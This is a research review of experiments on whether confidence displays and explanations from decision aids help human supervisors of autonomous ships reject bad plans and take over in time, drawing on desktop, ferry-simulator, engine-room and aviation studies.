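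The students asked for explanations when a mission looked difficult. This is worrying for a ship's supervisor because a crossing with one cargo ship looks easy even when the system has missed a fishing boat beyond it. The supervisor would have the least reason to request an explanation when the plan was bad for a reason they had not noticed.

With adaptive transparency, the system rather than the operator decides what to explain and when. Zhang and colleagues propose a framework that would base this decision on a real-time estimate of the operator's state, to reduce overload and make takeovers more timely. It might help a supervisor who is too busy to ask for an explanation, but nobody has tested it on supervisors. A system that also adapted to the complexity of the traffic would have to judge that complexity from what it had detected. If it missed a fishing boat, it would classify the encounter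 as simple and show the supervisor less.

Both problems are smaller if the display leaves out only the reasons. A list of detected vessels, or a mark on each one, is quick to check and could always stay on the screen, while the comparison of manoeuvres appears only when the supervisor presses a button. The supervisor can then see that the system has not detected the boat without first suspecting that something is wrong.

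## Showing the system's confidence: agreement with right and wrong advice

A supervisor has little reason to ask for an explanation of a plan that looks fine. Displaying the system's confidence in each plan could help them identify which ones need a closer look. If the system displayed 95% for most plans and 60% for a few, the supervisor could focus mostly on those few. This only works if the figure tends to be low when the plan is bad and supervisors check plans with low figures.

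To find out whether they do, experimenters have to include wrong advice and record how people respond to it. Several have done so, mostly with students making quick choices on a desktop computer.

### A confidence figure in a simple ship task

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested a confidence figure in a simplified collision avoidance task. They later published a fuller account, with a companion experiment, in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025). Fifty-six psychology students took part online. In each of 40 scenarios, the participant's ship met one other ship. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The participant then had eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose a manoeuvre. Afterwards they received a score for passing distance, efficiency and compliance with two simplified COLREGs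 rules.

Caskade recommended the better direction in 24 of the 32 scenarios that called for a turn (75%). In the eight scenarios that did not, it correctly advised staying on course every time. The 2022 paper describes the aid as highly reliable, which is generous given that a quarter of its recommended turns were wrong.

Half the participants saw a confidence figure next to each recommendation. The researchers based the figure on the scenario's difficulty, which they defined as greater when a left turn and a right turn led to more similar passing distances. They also made the aid err more often in difficult scenarios, as a real system probably would.

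| Difficulty | Scenarios | Displayed confidence | Advice actually right | Advice accepted (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 12 | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

The confidence figures made no significant difference to what participants did. Those who saw them accepted 76.2% of the correct turn recommendations, compared with 74.5% in the other group, and 60.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 51.3%. The second gap is the opposite of what the figures are meant to achieve, but each participant got only eight wrong recommendations, and it could easily be chance. Passing distances and trust ratings didn't differ significantly either.

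Going by the acceptance rates, participants handled the turn advice correctly about 67% of the time with the confidence figure and 68% without it. Both groups would have done better by accepting every turn recommendation, since 75% of the recommendations were correct.

### Why the figure didn't help

Participants accepted the aid's advice less often when problems were hard, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more. They accepted even right advice less often when the difficulty rose from medium to high. The researchers think participants learned from the feedback that the aid often erred on hard problems and trusted it less there. Participants may also have been overconfident about solving those problems themselves.

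If so, participants had already picked up what the figure showed. The figure was also a poor guide to the aid's accuracy. The displayed confidence ranged from 65% to 80% while the real accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%, so a participant who saw 78% could not know that the advice was certain to be right.

The confidence figure was also never a sufficient reason to reject the advice. When the choice is between left and right, a recommendation with a 65% chance of being correct is still more likely to be correct than the opposite turn. A low figure could help only participants who had their own judgement to weigh against the advice, but these participants were novices and the problem was designed to be hard to judge.

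"Wrong" advice in this task wasn't necessarily dangerous. Participants who accepted wrong advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that the aid's recommendations were scored on efficiency and rule compliance as well as safety, so the turn with the better total score could pass closer to the other ship.

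In the companion experiment, 72 students learned before they started that the aid, Caskade, considered passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules. Of its 32 turn recommendations, 28 were correct. Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with those from an earlier version of the task, reported in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020). Acceptance of correct turn advice was 72%, up from 66% in the earlier version, and acceptance of wrong advice was 68%, down from 85%.

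Those are the two changes a designer would want, but I would not put much weight on them in a design decision.

The comparison is between separate experiments that used different algorithms and instructions, and each participant saw only four wrong recommendations. The paper also gives two figures, 48% and 63%, for how often people in the earlier work accepted advice to turn left. The new rate of 61% is an improvement on the first but not the second. Within the new experiment, participants accepted wrong advice 68% of the time and right advice 72% of the time, so they were barely telling the two apart.

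### Four outcomes, and how agreement can mislead

Each piece of advice can end in one of four ways:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance |
| Person rejects it | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |

For a ship's supervisor, rejecting a plan means intervening. The share of wrong advice the supervisor rejects therefore corresponds to sensitivity, and the share of right advice they accept corresponds to specificity.

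A display can increase agreement, and even the number of correct decisions, without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. In this invented example, an aid gives right advice 90 times and wrong advice 10 times:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances (of 90) | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong rejections (of 90) | 18 | 9 |
| Correct rejections (of 10) | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong acceptances (of 10) | 4 | 6 |
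| Total agreement | 76 | 87 |
| Total correct decisions | 78 | 85 |

With the new display, the person is more willing to accept the aid's advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their *d′*, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, is 1.1 with the old display and 1.0 with the new one. Accepting more advice leads to seven more correct decisions because the aid is right so often. If it were right only 50 times in 100, the same acceptance rates would give 70 correct decisions with the old display and 65 with the new one.

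The value of the new display also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The display prevents nine wrong rejections but causes two more wrong acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than four and a half times as serious as a wrong rejection.

*Engineering visual displays to influence choice in automated decision support systems* (2018), a dissertation on route planning, describes an experiment that made one attribute of the routes more visually prominent without adding any information. People chose the recommended route up to 15% more often, including when it was worse than the alternatives.

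### A confidence label that was accurate

The uncrewed-vehicle experiments by Shayne Loft's group in Western Australia are a better test of confidence information, because the confidence shown matched the aid's actual accuracy. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions of the vehicle-choosing task described earlier, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The aid was right 75% of the time, and every student used both the simple and fuller displays.

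About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers told them meant 90% and 60% confidence. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 recommendations labeled "highly" confident were right, as were 30 of the 50 labeled "somewhat" confident.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for correct decisions | Workload (1–10) |
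|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no label | 85% | 72% | 11.9 s | 4.6 |
| Fuller, no label | 91% | 73% | 10.7 s | 4.3 |
| Simple, with label | 87% | 72% | 11.4 s | 4.5 |
| Fuller, with label | 91% | 73% | 10.7 s | 4.2 |

The fuller display made people more accurate and faster, and they found the task slightly less demanding. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from accepting right advice, while the share of wrong advice rejected hardly changed. Two of the group's earlier vehicle studies had found a similar imbalance. In this case *d′* did rise, so the students had become better at recognising right advice, not just more willing to agree. They still accepted wrong advice about a quarter of the time.

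The confidence label had no overall effect on anything the researchers measured, although the students did respond to it. When the aid was labelled "highly" confident, they accepted 91% of right advice but rejected only 64% of wrong advice. When it was labelled "somewhat" confident, they accepted 87% of right advice and rejected 74% of wrong advice. The label made students more likely to agree with the aid on half the missions and less likely to on the other half, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

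The same rates show that the students' own judgement improved decisions only when the aid was less confident. On the "somewhat confident" missions, following the aid every time would have given 60% correct decisions, and the students managed about 82%. On the "highly confident" missions, following it would have given 90%, and they managed about 88%. A label that persuaded people to accept the highly confident recommendations without checking them might therefore have saved effort and done little harm, at least where all mistakes are equally serious.

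Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had also hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to use the fuller display to find the aid's mistake, but they found no sign of this. The label shifted people's readiness to agree with the aid by a similar amount whichever display they had.

### When confidence information has helped

Other experiments have had better results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft discuss one by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But when the aid displayed low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, and many pilots did the opposite of what it recommended. That strategy worked well for the icing aid but would have been a bad one for the vehicle aid, which was right 60% of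 the time at its lowest confidence level.

So a confidence figure is most useful when it changes the best decision. In the cockpit task, low confidence practically determined what to do. In the ship and vehicle tasks, the best response to low confidence was to look harder, which takes time and skill.

Graded alarms, which add an intermediate stage such as "potentially too high" between silence and a full alarm, are another partial success. They have improved performance in experiments where people had a second task to do at the same time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that people rely more on confidence information when they have less time to check for themselves. Bartlett and McCarley, however, found no benefit from confidence information when people had only one task, judging whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. They tried both percentages and odds, so the format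 probably wasn't the problem.

Although nobody in these experiments was supervising a ship, this is mildly encouraging for a supervisor with several ships, who resembles the busy participants more than the ones counting dots.

### More information and less checking

If a display gives clear explanations, people may stop checking it against anything else. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) could observe checking directly because they gave participants a calculator for verifying the aid's advice. Using the calculator cost money, and the researchers also varied how much money was at stake in each decision.

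When more was at stake, participants checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display didn't make their decisions more accurate, but it reduced how often they used the calculator and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-stakes decisions.

Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable for their task because people reached the same accuracy with less effort. It would worry a ship designer more. The calculator gave people a separate way to check the aid, as radar or the view from the window does for collision avoidance software. If supervisors rely on the system's account of itself instead, they may usually do equally well, but they could miss a boat that the account leaves out.

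Time pressure makes checking advice even harder. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants under time pressure made worse decisions and reported a higher workload. The more transparent display raised trust in the aid but did not offset the effects of time pressure.

The aid's reliability also matters. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 193 people an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. With a moderately transparent display, people using the less reliable aid responded less accurately to its correct advice than people using the more reliable one. This difference disappeared with a more transparent display, presumably because people could see for themselves when the advice was correct.

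Among people with the more transparent display, those using the 65% aid rejected 76% of wrong advice, while those using the 90% aid rejected only 65%, about the same as with the less transparent display (67%). The researchers think that people examined the information less closely when the aid was usually right, although they had no eye tracking to confirm it. Transparency offset the effect of an aid's bad reputation but not the effect of a good one, and any collision avoidance system that an owner would buy will have a good reputation.

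### Information without a recommendation

One proposed remedy is to show people the analysis but not the answer, so that they have to think. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They gave 142 students no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

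People chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. Extra information improved accuracy significantly only when a recommendation came with it. The interaction between the two was not significant, so this isn't strong evidence that they work better together. But the results don't support the idea that people do better when the system gives no recommendation.

The students seemed to read more carefully without a recommendation. After each mission, those with extra information had to say whether it was accurate, and they were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Having to answer this question may also have made everyone more careful, which would hide some of the complacency that recommendations cause.

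Designers can't delay showing an autonomous ship's plan for long, because the ship is about to carry it out. They could still show the detected vessels and the type of encounter a few seconds before showing the planned turn. Based on these results, that might get supervisors to look at the traffic a little more closely, but it would use up part of the notice window for an uncertain gain.

### The wider pattern

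Sargent, Walters and Wickens combined experiments from many fields in a 2023 meta-analysis. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports the average effects of adding transparency, on a standardised scale where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large:

| Outcome | Overall | Routine operation | When the automation failed |
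|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, but by less than half as much when it failed. Dependence on the automation also rose most when it failed, although ideally it would have fallen then. The averages may come from different experiments, so the table doesn't show that greater dependence limited the benefit. The results are consistent with the vehicle experiments, where transparency mostly helped people accept correct advice.

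The large overall effect on errors also needs some caution. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis found no clear average benefit. Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence figures, and say this contradicts what the Sargent meta-analysis led them to expect. The results conflict less if "transparency" covers too many things to have a single effect. That meta-analysis grouped confidence ratings with raw data and instructions about the algorithm, and raw data let a person check advice in a way that a figure like "72%" doesn't.

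In Short's own two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people were given the raw data and decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow, using forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable. Transparency seemed to help most with the less reliable forecasts, as in the 2023 vehicle experiment, but Short describes these results only as trends.

*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that more transparency improved accuracy only for participants with good attention control. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when some users don't improve, so a shipping company can't assume that transparency will help all its supervisors.

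### From the desktop to the ship

A ship experiment that reports only how often supervisors agreed with the system, or only how many decisions were correct, can't show whether supervisors judged better or were just more willing to agree. It needs enough bad plans to measure correct rejections properly. Pharmer and colleagues used eight per person, too few to tell whether a nine-point difference was real.

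The acceptance rates themselves don't transfer to real ships, because the aids in these experiments were wrong far more often than a ship's software should be. Suppose supervisors accepted 91% of good plans and rejected 73% of bad ones, as the students with the fuller display did, and the software produced 10 bad plans in 1,000. They would stop about 7 bad plans and interrupt about 89 good ones. Real supervisors would soon tire of making about 12 needless interruptions for every bad plan they stopped, so they would probably intervene less and miss more of the bad plans.

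Rejecting advice was also much easier in the desktop task. The students chose between two vehicles, so correctly rejecting one gave them the right answer, whereas a supervisor who correctly rejects a turn to starboard still has to find a better manoeuvre. The students also learned after every trial whether the aid had been right. At sea, an unnecessary takeover usually looks like a success because no collision follows.

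In the vehicle and ship tasks, people responded to a proposal, whereas a supervisor may have to notice that an action already under way has gone wrong. Gegoff and colleagues point out that such supervision may need different kinds of transparency. The nuclear plant experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* suggest that benefits found with one kind of automation may not carry over to another.

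Experience could help or hinder an operator. An officer is better placed than a student to use a low confidence figure, because the officer has their own manoeuvre to compare with the plan. But the complacency that Endsley describes could cancel that advantage.

A confidence label could be more useful when errors are rare than it was in the vehicle experiment, where half the missions carried the lower label. Suppose the ship's software marked 50 of its 1,000 plans as uncertain, and those 50 included 8 of the 10 bad plans. A supervisor could then find most of the bad plans by studying one encounter in twenty. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest testing rare low-confidence labels, and testing labels on people who have other work to do. People supervising eight ships would be good participants for both tests.

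The other two bad plans are more worrying because the system would mark them as confident. If the software hasn't detected a fishing boat, it calculates its confidence as if the boat weren't there. The students did worst when wrong recommendations were labelled "highly confident", accepting more than a third of them. A ship experiment should therefore include a few encounters in which the system shows high confidence but has missed something, and should report those results separately.

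## How display features affect the time operators take to step in

A supervisor who recognises a bad plan still has to stop it in time. There is almost no direct evidence on whether displays that show more of the system's reasoning make ships' supervisors step in sooner or later. Researchers have timed takeovers and have varied how much reasoning a display shows, but rarely in the same experiment. Most of what is known comes from studies that timed only part of the process or tested people on other kinds of equipment.

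### Four intervals before a takeover

The time a supervisor takes to step in is made up of four intervals, and different display features are likely to affect each one.

| Interval | It ends when the supervisor... | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | turns to the ship or reading that matters | Alerts and highlighting |
| Comprehension time | knows what the system has concluded and plans to do | Labels, a planned track, a clear layout |
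| Time to decide | has chosen whether to intervene and what to do instead | Forecasts and ready-made alternatives |
| Time to take control | has command of the ship | Simpler controls and a faster data link |

Procedures can also add delays that no display can shorten. In the operating routine that Zhang and colleagues describe, the system first gets a set period to solve the problem alone, and the operator consults a group leader before acting.

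Studies often merge the intervals or measure only one. In the 56 runs, the fastest student took control 15 seconds after the alert, a time that includes everything from reading the chart to pressing the button. The experiment with 34 navigators measured comprehension time, while the vehicle-choosing experiments measured comprehension and decision together. This difference may explain why a fuller display slowed the navigators but helped the students choosing vehicles make correct decisions about a second sooner. Displayed reasoning takes time to read, but it can save operators from working it out themselves.

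These invented figures, in seconds, show how that could happen to a ship's supervisor:

| | Simple display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 10 | 10 |
| Comprehension time | 30 | 45 |
| Time to decide | 60 | 35 |
| Time to take control | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 100 |

The fuller display adds 15 seconds of reading, but the supervisor steps in 10 seconds sooner. If the reasoning had not helped with the decision, the total would have been 125 seconds. An experiment that measured only comprehension time would give the same result whether or not the reasoning helped.

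### A time budget for a head-on meeting

Whether 15 seconds matters depends on how much time there is. Suppose two ships meet head-on, each doing 15 knots. They close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. If the system alerts the supervisor when they are 5 miles apart, they will meet in 10 minutes. If the autonomous ship has to start its turn by the time they are 2 miles apart, the supervisor has less time than that:

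$$\text{time budget} = \frac{5 - 2}{0.5} = 6 \text{ minutes}$$

Fifteen seconds is about 4% of that time. If only the autonomous ship turns, a 30-degree turn straight after the alert takes it past the other ship at a distance of about 1.3 miles. Waiting until the ships are 2 miles apart reduces that distance to about half a mile. Each 15 seconds of delay reduces the passing distance by about 60 metres. A designer could make up for the extra reading time by setting the alert to sound when the ships are an eighth of a mile farther apart.

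With a notice window of 60 seconds, the same 15 seconds is a quarter of the time available. A supervisor who needs 50 seconds with a simple display would need 65 with the fuller one, so the ship would start turning 5 seconds before the takeover. The supervisor can still take over at that point, but the officers on the other ship may already have responded to the turn, and they would then have to interpret another change of course when the supervisor corrects it.

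The time an operator takes to notice a problem matters far more when they supervise several ships. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal for one operator to supervise up to six ships in quiet open water, inspecting each for about 10 minutes every hour. Each ship would go unwatched for 50 minutes at a time, during which the two ships in the example would come 25 miles closer together. A dangerous encounter could therefore begin and end between inspections. However good the display was, the supervisor would depend on the system's alert, because nobody would be looking at that ship's display.

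### When an early takeover is a mistake

A short takeover time is not always a good result, because an operator can take over too early or when there is no need to. Zhang and colleagues list three errors operators can make when deciding whether to switch to manual control: taking over unnecessarily, failing to take over when needed, and taking over at the wrong time.

Suppose the autonomous ship is the stand-on vessel in a crossing. The CPA is half a mile, but the other ship still has plenty of time to give way. A supervisor who takes over and turns immediately may turn at the same moment as the other ship, and the two manoeuvres could cancel each other out. The same takeover might be right five minutes later, once the other ship is clearly not giving way. If the supervisor waits too long, no turn will get the ship clear.

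To judge timing, an experimenter therefore has to define a period for each encounter, from the earliest justified takeover to the latest one that would work. Average times can hide failures. Suppose a takeover is useful only between 2 and 4 minutes after the alert. If ten supervisors all took over at 3 minutes, the display would have worked well. If five took over at 1 minute and five at 5 minutes, the average would still be 3 minutes, but all ten would have acted too early or too late.

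### Engineers who looked at a fault and missed it

The clearest maritime evidence on how display layout affects what operators notice comes from engine-room monitoring. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) describes an experiment in which 16 marine engineers, with an average of about four years at sea, used two versions of a screen to monitor a simulated engine room as if from a control centre ashore.

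Both versions grouped the readings by the question they helped answer, such as whether the cylinders were getting enough cooling. One version showed every reading. The other showed only the most important ones and put the rest in boxes that opened with a click. The researchers hoped that fewer, more informative readings would make the screen easier to take in.

Each engineer monitored four scenarios, each nine and a half minutes long. Each scenario included two faults, such as a worn cooling-water pump or a blocked air filter, and each fault lasted two minutes. The engineers had to say aloud which reading was abnormal. Both versions always displayed at least one reading that revealed the fault, so nobody had to open a box to find it.

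In the two easier scenarios, the engineers detected faults about equally often and equally fast with either screen. In the two harder ones, they responded significantly faster to both faults, detected them more often and understood the engine's condition better when the screen showed everything. They also found the task less demanding, even though there was more on the screen.

The boxes seem to have caused the problem. The researchers expected the engineers to open them occasionally, when the main readings were unclear, but most used them continually, and their attention stayed around the mouse cursor. The paper calls this attentional tunnelling, which means concentrating on one piece of information for so long that one misses others. Opening the boxes may also have become an extra task that the engineers could manage in easy scenarios but not in hard ones.

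According to the paper, every engineer looked at the readings that revealed the faults at least once during the two minutes, but some did not realise that the readings had changed. Psychologists call this change blindness. To investigate this, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the engineers for the current value of a reading and whether the system it belonged to was working adequately.

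Engineers' wrong answers about a value helped to show what kind of mistake they had made. In one scenario, a cooling-water pressure fell from 2.1 to 1.5 bar. An engineer who answered 2.1 had remembered the original value but missed the change, while one who answered 1.8 had remembered neither value. In the easier scenarios, engineers using the boxes forgot both values less often but missed the change more often. Spending longer on each group of readings seems to have helped them remember the values but made them worse at noticing changes.

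In the harder scenarios, some engineers gave the new value correctly but still failed to recognise the fault. The researchers suggest that the new value had overwritten the old one in memory. They also acknowledge that the simulated engine did not always behave as participants expected and that a short introduction could not fully correct this. These engineers may instead have known that the pressure was 1.5 bar but not that this was too low. If so, their problem was comprehension, and a label showing the normal range might have helped more than a rearranged screen.

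The researchers counted every missed fault as a response of 120 seconds, the longest possible, so a screen could have a shorter average response time because people missed fewer faults. For example, if 10 of 16 engineers noticed a fault after 40 seconds with one screen, and 14 of 16 noticed it after 50 seconds with another, the averages would be 70 and 59 seconds. The second screen would appear faster even though the engineers who noticed the fault took longer to do so. In the experiment, the two faults with faster responses were also the two that engineers detected more often with the full screen, so the shorter averages may mostly reflect fewer missed faults.

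That is still an important gain, since a supervisor who misses a bad plan never steps in. But the study is small, and its harder scenarios contained different faults from the easier ones, so it can't show whether the boxes caused trouble because the work was harder or because of the particular faults.

The result suggests that putting explanations behind a button is risky, because a supervisor who keeps opening them for one ship could miss a boat that appears elsewhere on the same radar screen. *Advancing maritime technology* recommends making changes stand out if a display encourages people to concentrate on one part of it. A collision avoidance display could highlight any vessel whose course or speed had changed since the system made its plan. That would help a supervisor notice the ship that slows from 9 knots to 5 just as the turn begins, provided the system had detected it.

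### Pilots who did better with less on the screen

The engineers did better when the screen showed everything, but a US Army experiment found the opposite. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave 24 Army aviators a computer test that required them to do four tasks at once. An automated system estimated their workload and could take over part of the work when it became too heavy.

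The study compared two displays and two kinds of handoff. The transparent display showed what the automation was doing and why, while the opaque display did not. In a voluntary handoff, the pilot chose to activate the automation. In a forced handoff, the system activated it without the pilot's approval. Every pilot completed one session with each of the four combinations.

The transparent display increased pilots' workload, which Vogl and colleagues had expected it to reduce. Pilots handled several tasks less efficiently and were worse at monitoring the systems they were responsible for. They were also worse at understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next. The display did not significantly increase their trust in the automation.

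The 34 navigators' workload did not rise, probably because interpreting the display was their only task. The pilots had to take time from other tasks to read about the automation. A supervisor with one ship in open water is like the navigators, while a supervisor with several ships and an alert on one of them is closer to the pilots. In the second case, extra reading could delay both taking over the ship with the alert and noticing trouble on another.

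Pilots also kept a much better understanding of the situation across handoffs they had chosen themselves, and they relied on the automation more appropriately. The best combination overall was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasoning by default and showing it only in certain phases of a flight or when the pilot asks for it.

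A ship designer shouldn't copy that recommendation without further testing. The experiment measured workload, awareness and trust rather than the time to take control, and its pilots were handing work to the automation, whereas a ship's supervisor has to take it back. The pilots also had their own tasks to perform. A ship supervisor's main job is to judge the automation, and they would have less information for doing that if the system hid its reasoning.

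Showing information only on request also caused trouble for the engineers. The two studies are compatible if having something extra to attend to slows people down, whether a box to open or a running commentary to read. If so, the amount of information on the screen may matter less than whether the supervisor can see the important part without searching for it.

### Twenty or sixty seconds to take over a ferry

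The most direct evidence on takeover times comes from a Norwegian simulator experiment with milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre autonomous passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) used the simulator's logs to work out when operators took control. The 32 participants were split evenly between licensed navigators and people who regularly played video games.

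The scenario started with the ferry crossing the canal autonomously at 3 knots. A boat approached, and the ferry correctly slowed to a stop to let it pass. But stopping left the ferry in the path of a second boat travelling at about 5 knots. The system could deal with only one boat at a time, so the operator had to press a button to take control and steer the ferry clear with a joystick.

Cheng and colleagues measured takeover time from the moment the second boat left its berth to the moment the operator switched the ferry to manual control, so it covers all four intervals, including the time to notice. The operator had either 20 or 60 seconds before the boats would collide, depending on the run. At 5 knots, the second boat was about 50 or 150 metres away when timing began.

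The experiment varied one display feature, a warning for the operator to take over. The warning, the time available and the complexity of the task each had a significant effect on takeover time. The operator supervised three ferries among 15 boats in the complex version of the task, and one ferry among fewer than ten boats in the simple version. In ten sessions, the ferry collided before the operator had taken control, and in three more it collided afterwards.

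Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) report on the wider experiment in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Participants performed worse when they had three vessels, only 20 seconds available, or no decision support system. The five factors match those of Cheng and colleagues one for one, so the decision support system is probably the same feature as Cheng and colleagues' warning. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. Participants who had watched for 30 minutes before the critical event were more bored than those who had watched for 5, but this had only minor effects on their performance.

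Changing the display in this experiment affected takeover time. But a warning is a very limited kind of transparency. It alerts operators when they are needed, which should mostly shorten the time they take to notice that. The experiment did not compare a bare warning with one that explained the problem, so it can't show whether displaying the system's reasoning would have made operators faster or slower.

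A warning also works only when the system detects the problem. Runs without the warning resemble failures the system has not detected, but don't fully reproduce them, because participants in a short experiment probably expect something to go wrong.

The time available had the largest effect on takeover performance, partly because a shorter period would cause more failures even if operators behaved the same way. An operator who takes 30 seconds to step in is in time if 60 seconds are available, but has already collided if there are only 20. For the same reason, a designer can't simply use the average time from this experiment as the notice window for another ship.

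The effect of task complexity is also hard to isolate. Cheng and colleagues' statistical model gives a 31% chance that an operator in the complex version would fail to take over before a collision, but that version had both more ferries and more traffic. Operators with three ferries also had to switch the main view between them, which operators with one ferry didn't have to do. Showing all three ferries at once might have removed some of the delay, though it would also have made each view smaller.

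Cheng and colleagues also considered whether operators took over while there was still room to manoeuvre. They called a takeover adequate if both boats were farther from the ferry than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. A boat doing 5 knots covers that distance in six seconds, so an operator could meet this standard and still have almost no time to steer. The margin is reasonable for small boats in a canal, but a cargo ship would need a far larger one.

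### Other studies of ship operators

Zhang and colleagues cite two more studies that recorded when operators acted. Man and colleagues (2018) gave people monitoring ships remotely a questionnaire on situation awareness, and recorded what they decided in different scenarios and when. Vagale and colleagues (2022) logged when operators switched to manual control in a training simulator. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither study compared displays, so they offer ways to measure takeovers but no evidence about transparency.

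One case study compared two displays but could not measure takeover time, because the operator was already controlling the ship remotely. In *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels*, Adnan, Wang and Perera (2024) argue that limited situation awareness can lead operators to make poor decisions in complex surroundings. Zhang and colleagues report that the operator in the simulator study handled an encounter using radar alone and then with an added camera that had a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, a more cautious and safer manoeuvre. The operator also said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment of the situation.

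That remark suggests that a better view could help operators understand the situation faster, but it is one person's impression. The cautious manoeuvre is more interesting because a display that leads operators to choose a safer manoeuvre could leave the ships farther apart even if the operators take over somewhat later.

### Captains called to the bridge

On ships today, an officer on watch who is in difficulty calls the captain to the bridge, and the captain takes over knowing little about the situation. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about these calls. They treated the ship as a system that, from the captain's point of view, had been running by itself.

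The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. For the most stressful call they could remember, they reported taking about 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

Three minutes would fit within the six minutes available in the head-on meeting and leave another three for deciding and acting, but it would be too long for a notice window of one or two minutes. Nine captains said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency, and the longest estimate was 10, so a system designed around the average would give some captains too little time.

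The captains recalled these times from memory, and the times include getting to the bridge, which an operator already in a control centre does not have to do. The captain also has a colleague who can explain the problem, and the survey suggests that this is valuable. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment effective.

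The comparison is not entirely fair, because an alarm usually indicates a single condition, while an officer can describe the whole situation and answer questions. But the supervisor of an autonomous ship may have to rely on the equipment alone. To replace the officer, a display would have to show what is wrong, what the system has already tried and how long the supervisor has left to step in.

Porathe, in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, presents early concepts for a display meant to help operators get "into the loop" quickly when a ship suddenly needs help after a long period of trouble-free automation. The work is in progress, so the concepts still need testing.

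The ferry simulator would be a good place to test whether explaining a warning helps operators step in. Every operator could get a warning at the same moment, but in half the runs it would also identify the second boat and state that the ferry had no plan for avoiding it. Eye tracking could show when operators first looked at that boat, and the logs already show when they took control. If the explanation helped, operators should look at the boat sooner and take over with more room to manoeuvre. Running the test with both 20 and 60 seconds available would show whether the explanation still helped when operators had little time to read it.

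## What simulator studies can and cannot show about trust calibration

Fast takeovers help only if supervisors override the plans that need overriding. Trust is calibrated when supervisors rely on the system where it is reliable and step in where it isn't. Researchers often report higher trust scores, better situation awareness or more agreement with the system, but none of these results is enough to establish calibration.

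### What a claim of calibration requires

To show calibration, an experimenter needs a system whose reliability varies, supervisors who have some way to tell when it varies, and evidence that their trust or reliance changes with it. In the earlier example, the software plans well in 99 of 100 open-water encounters but only 70 of 100 near a fishing fleet. If supervisors can't see from the display and don't know from experience that the software is less reliable near the fleet, they can't adjust their trust without a new display or more training.

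Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, explains why experimenters have to vary a system's reliability. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A supervisor who trusts every machine about 70% will look well calibrated with software that is right 70% of the time, and the experimenter can detect this coincidence only by changing the software. Miller also wants participants to do a task with measurable results and to know that they can lose something by trusting wrongly. To measure trust through behaviour, the experimenter must let them choose whether to rely on the system.

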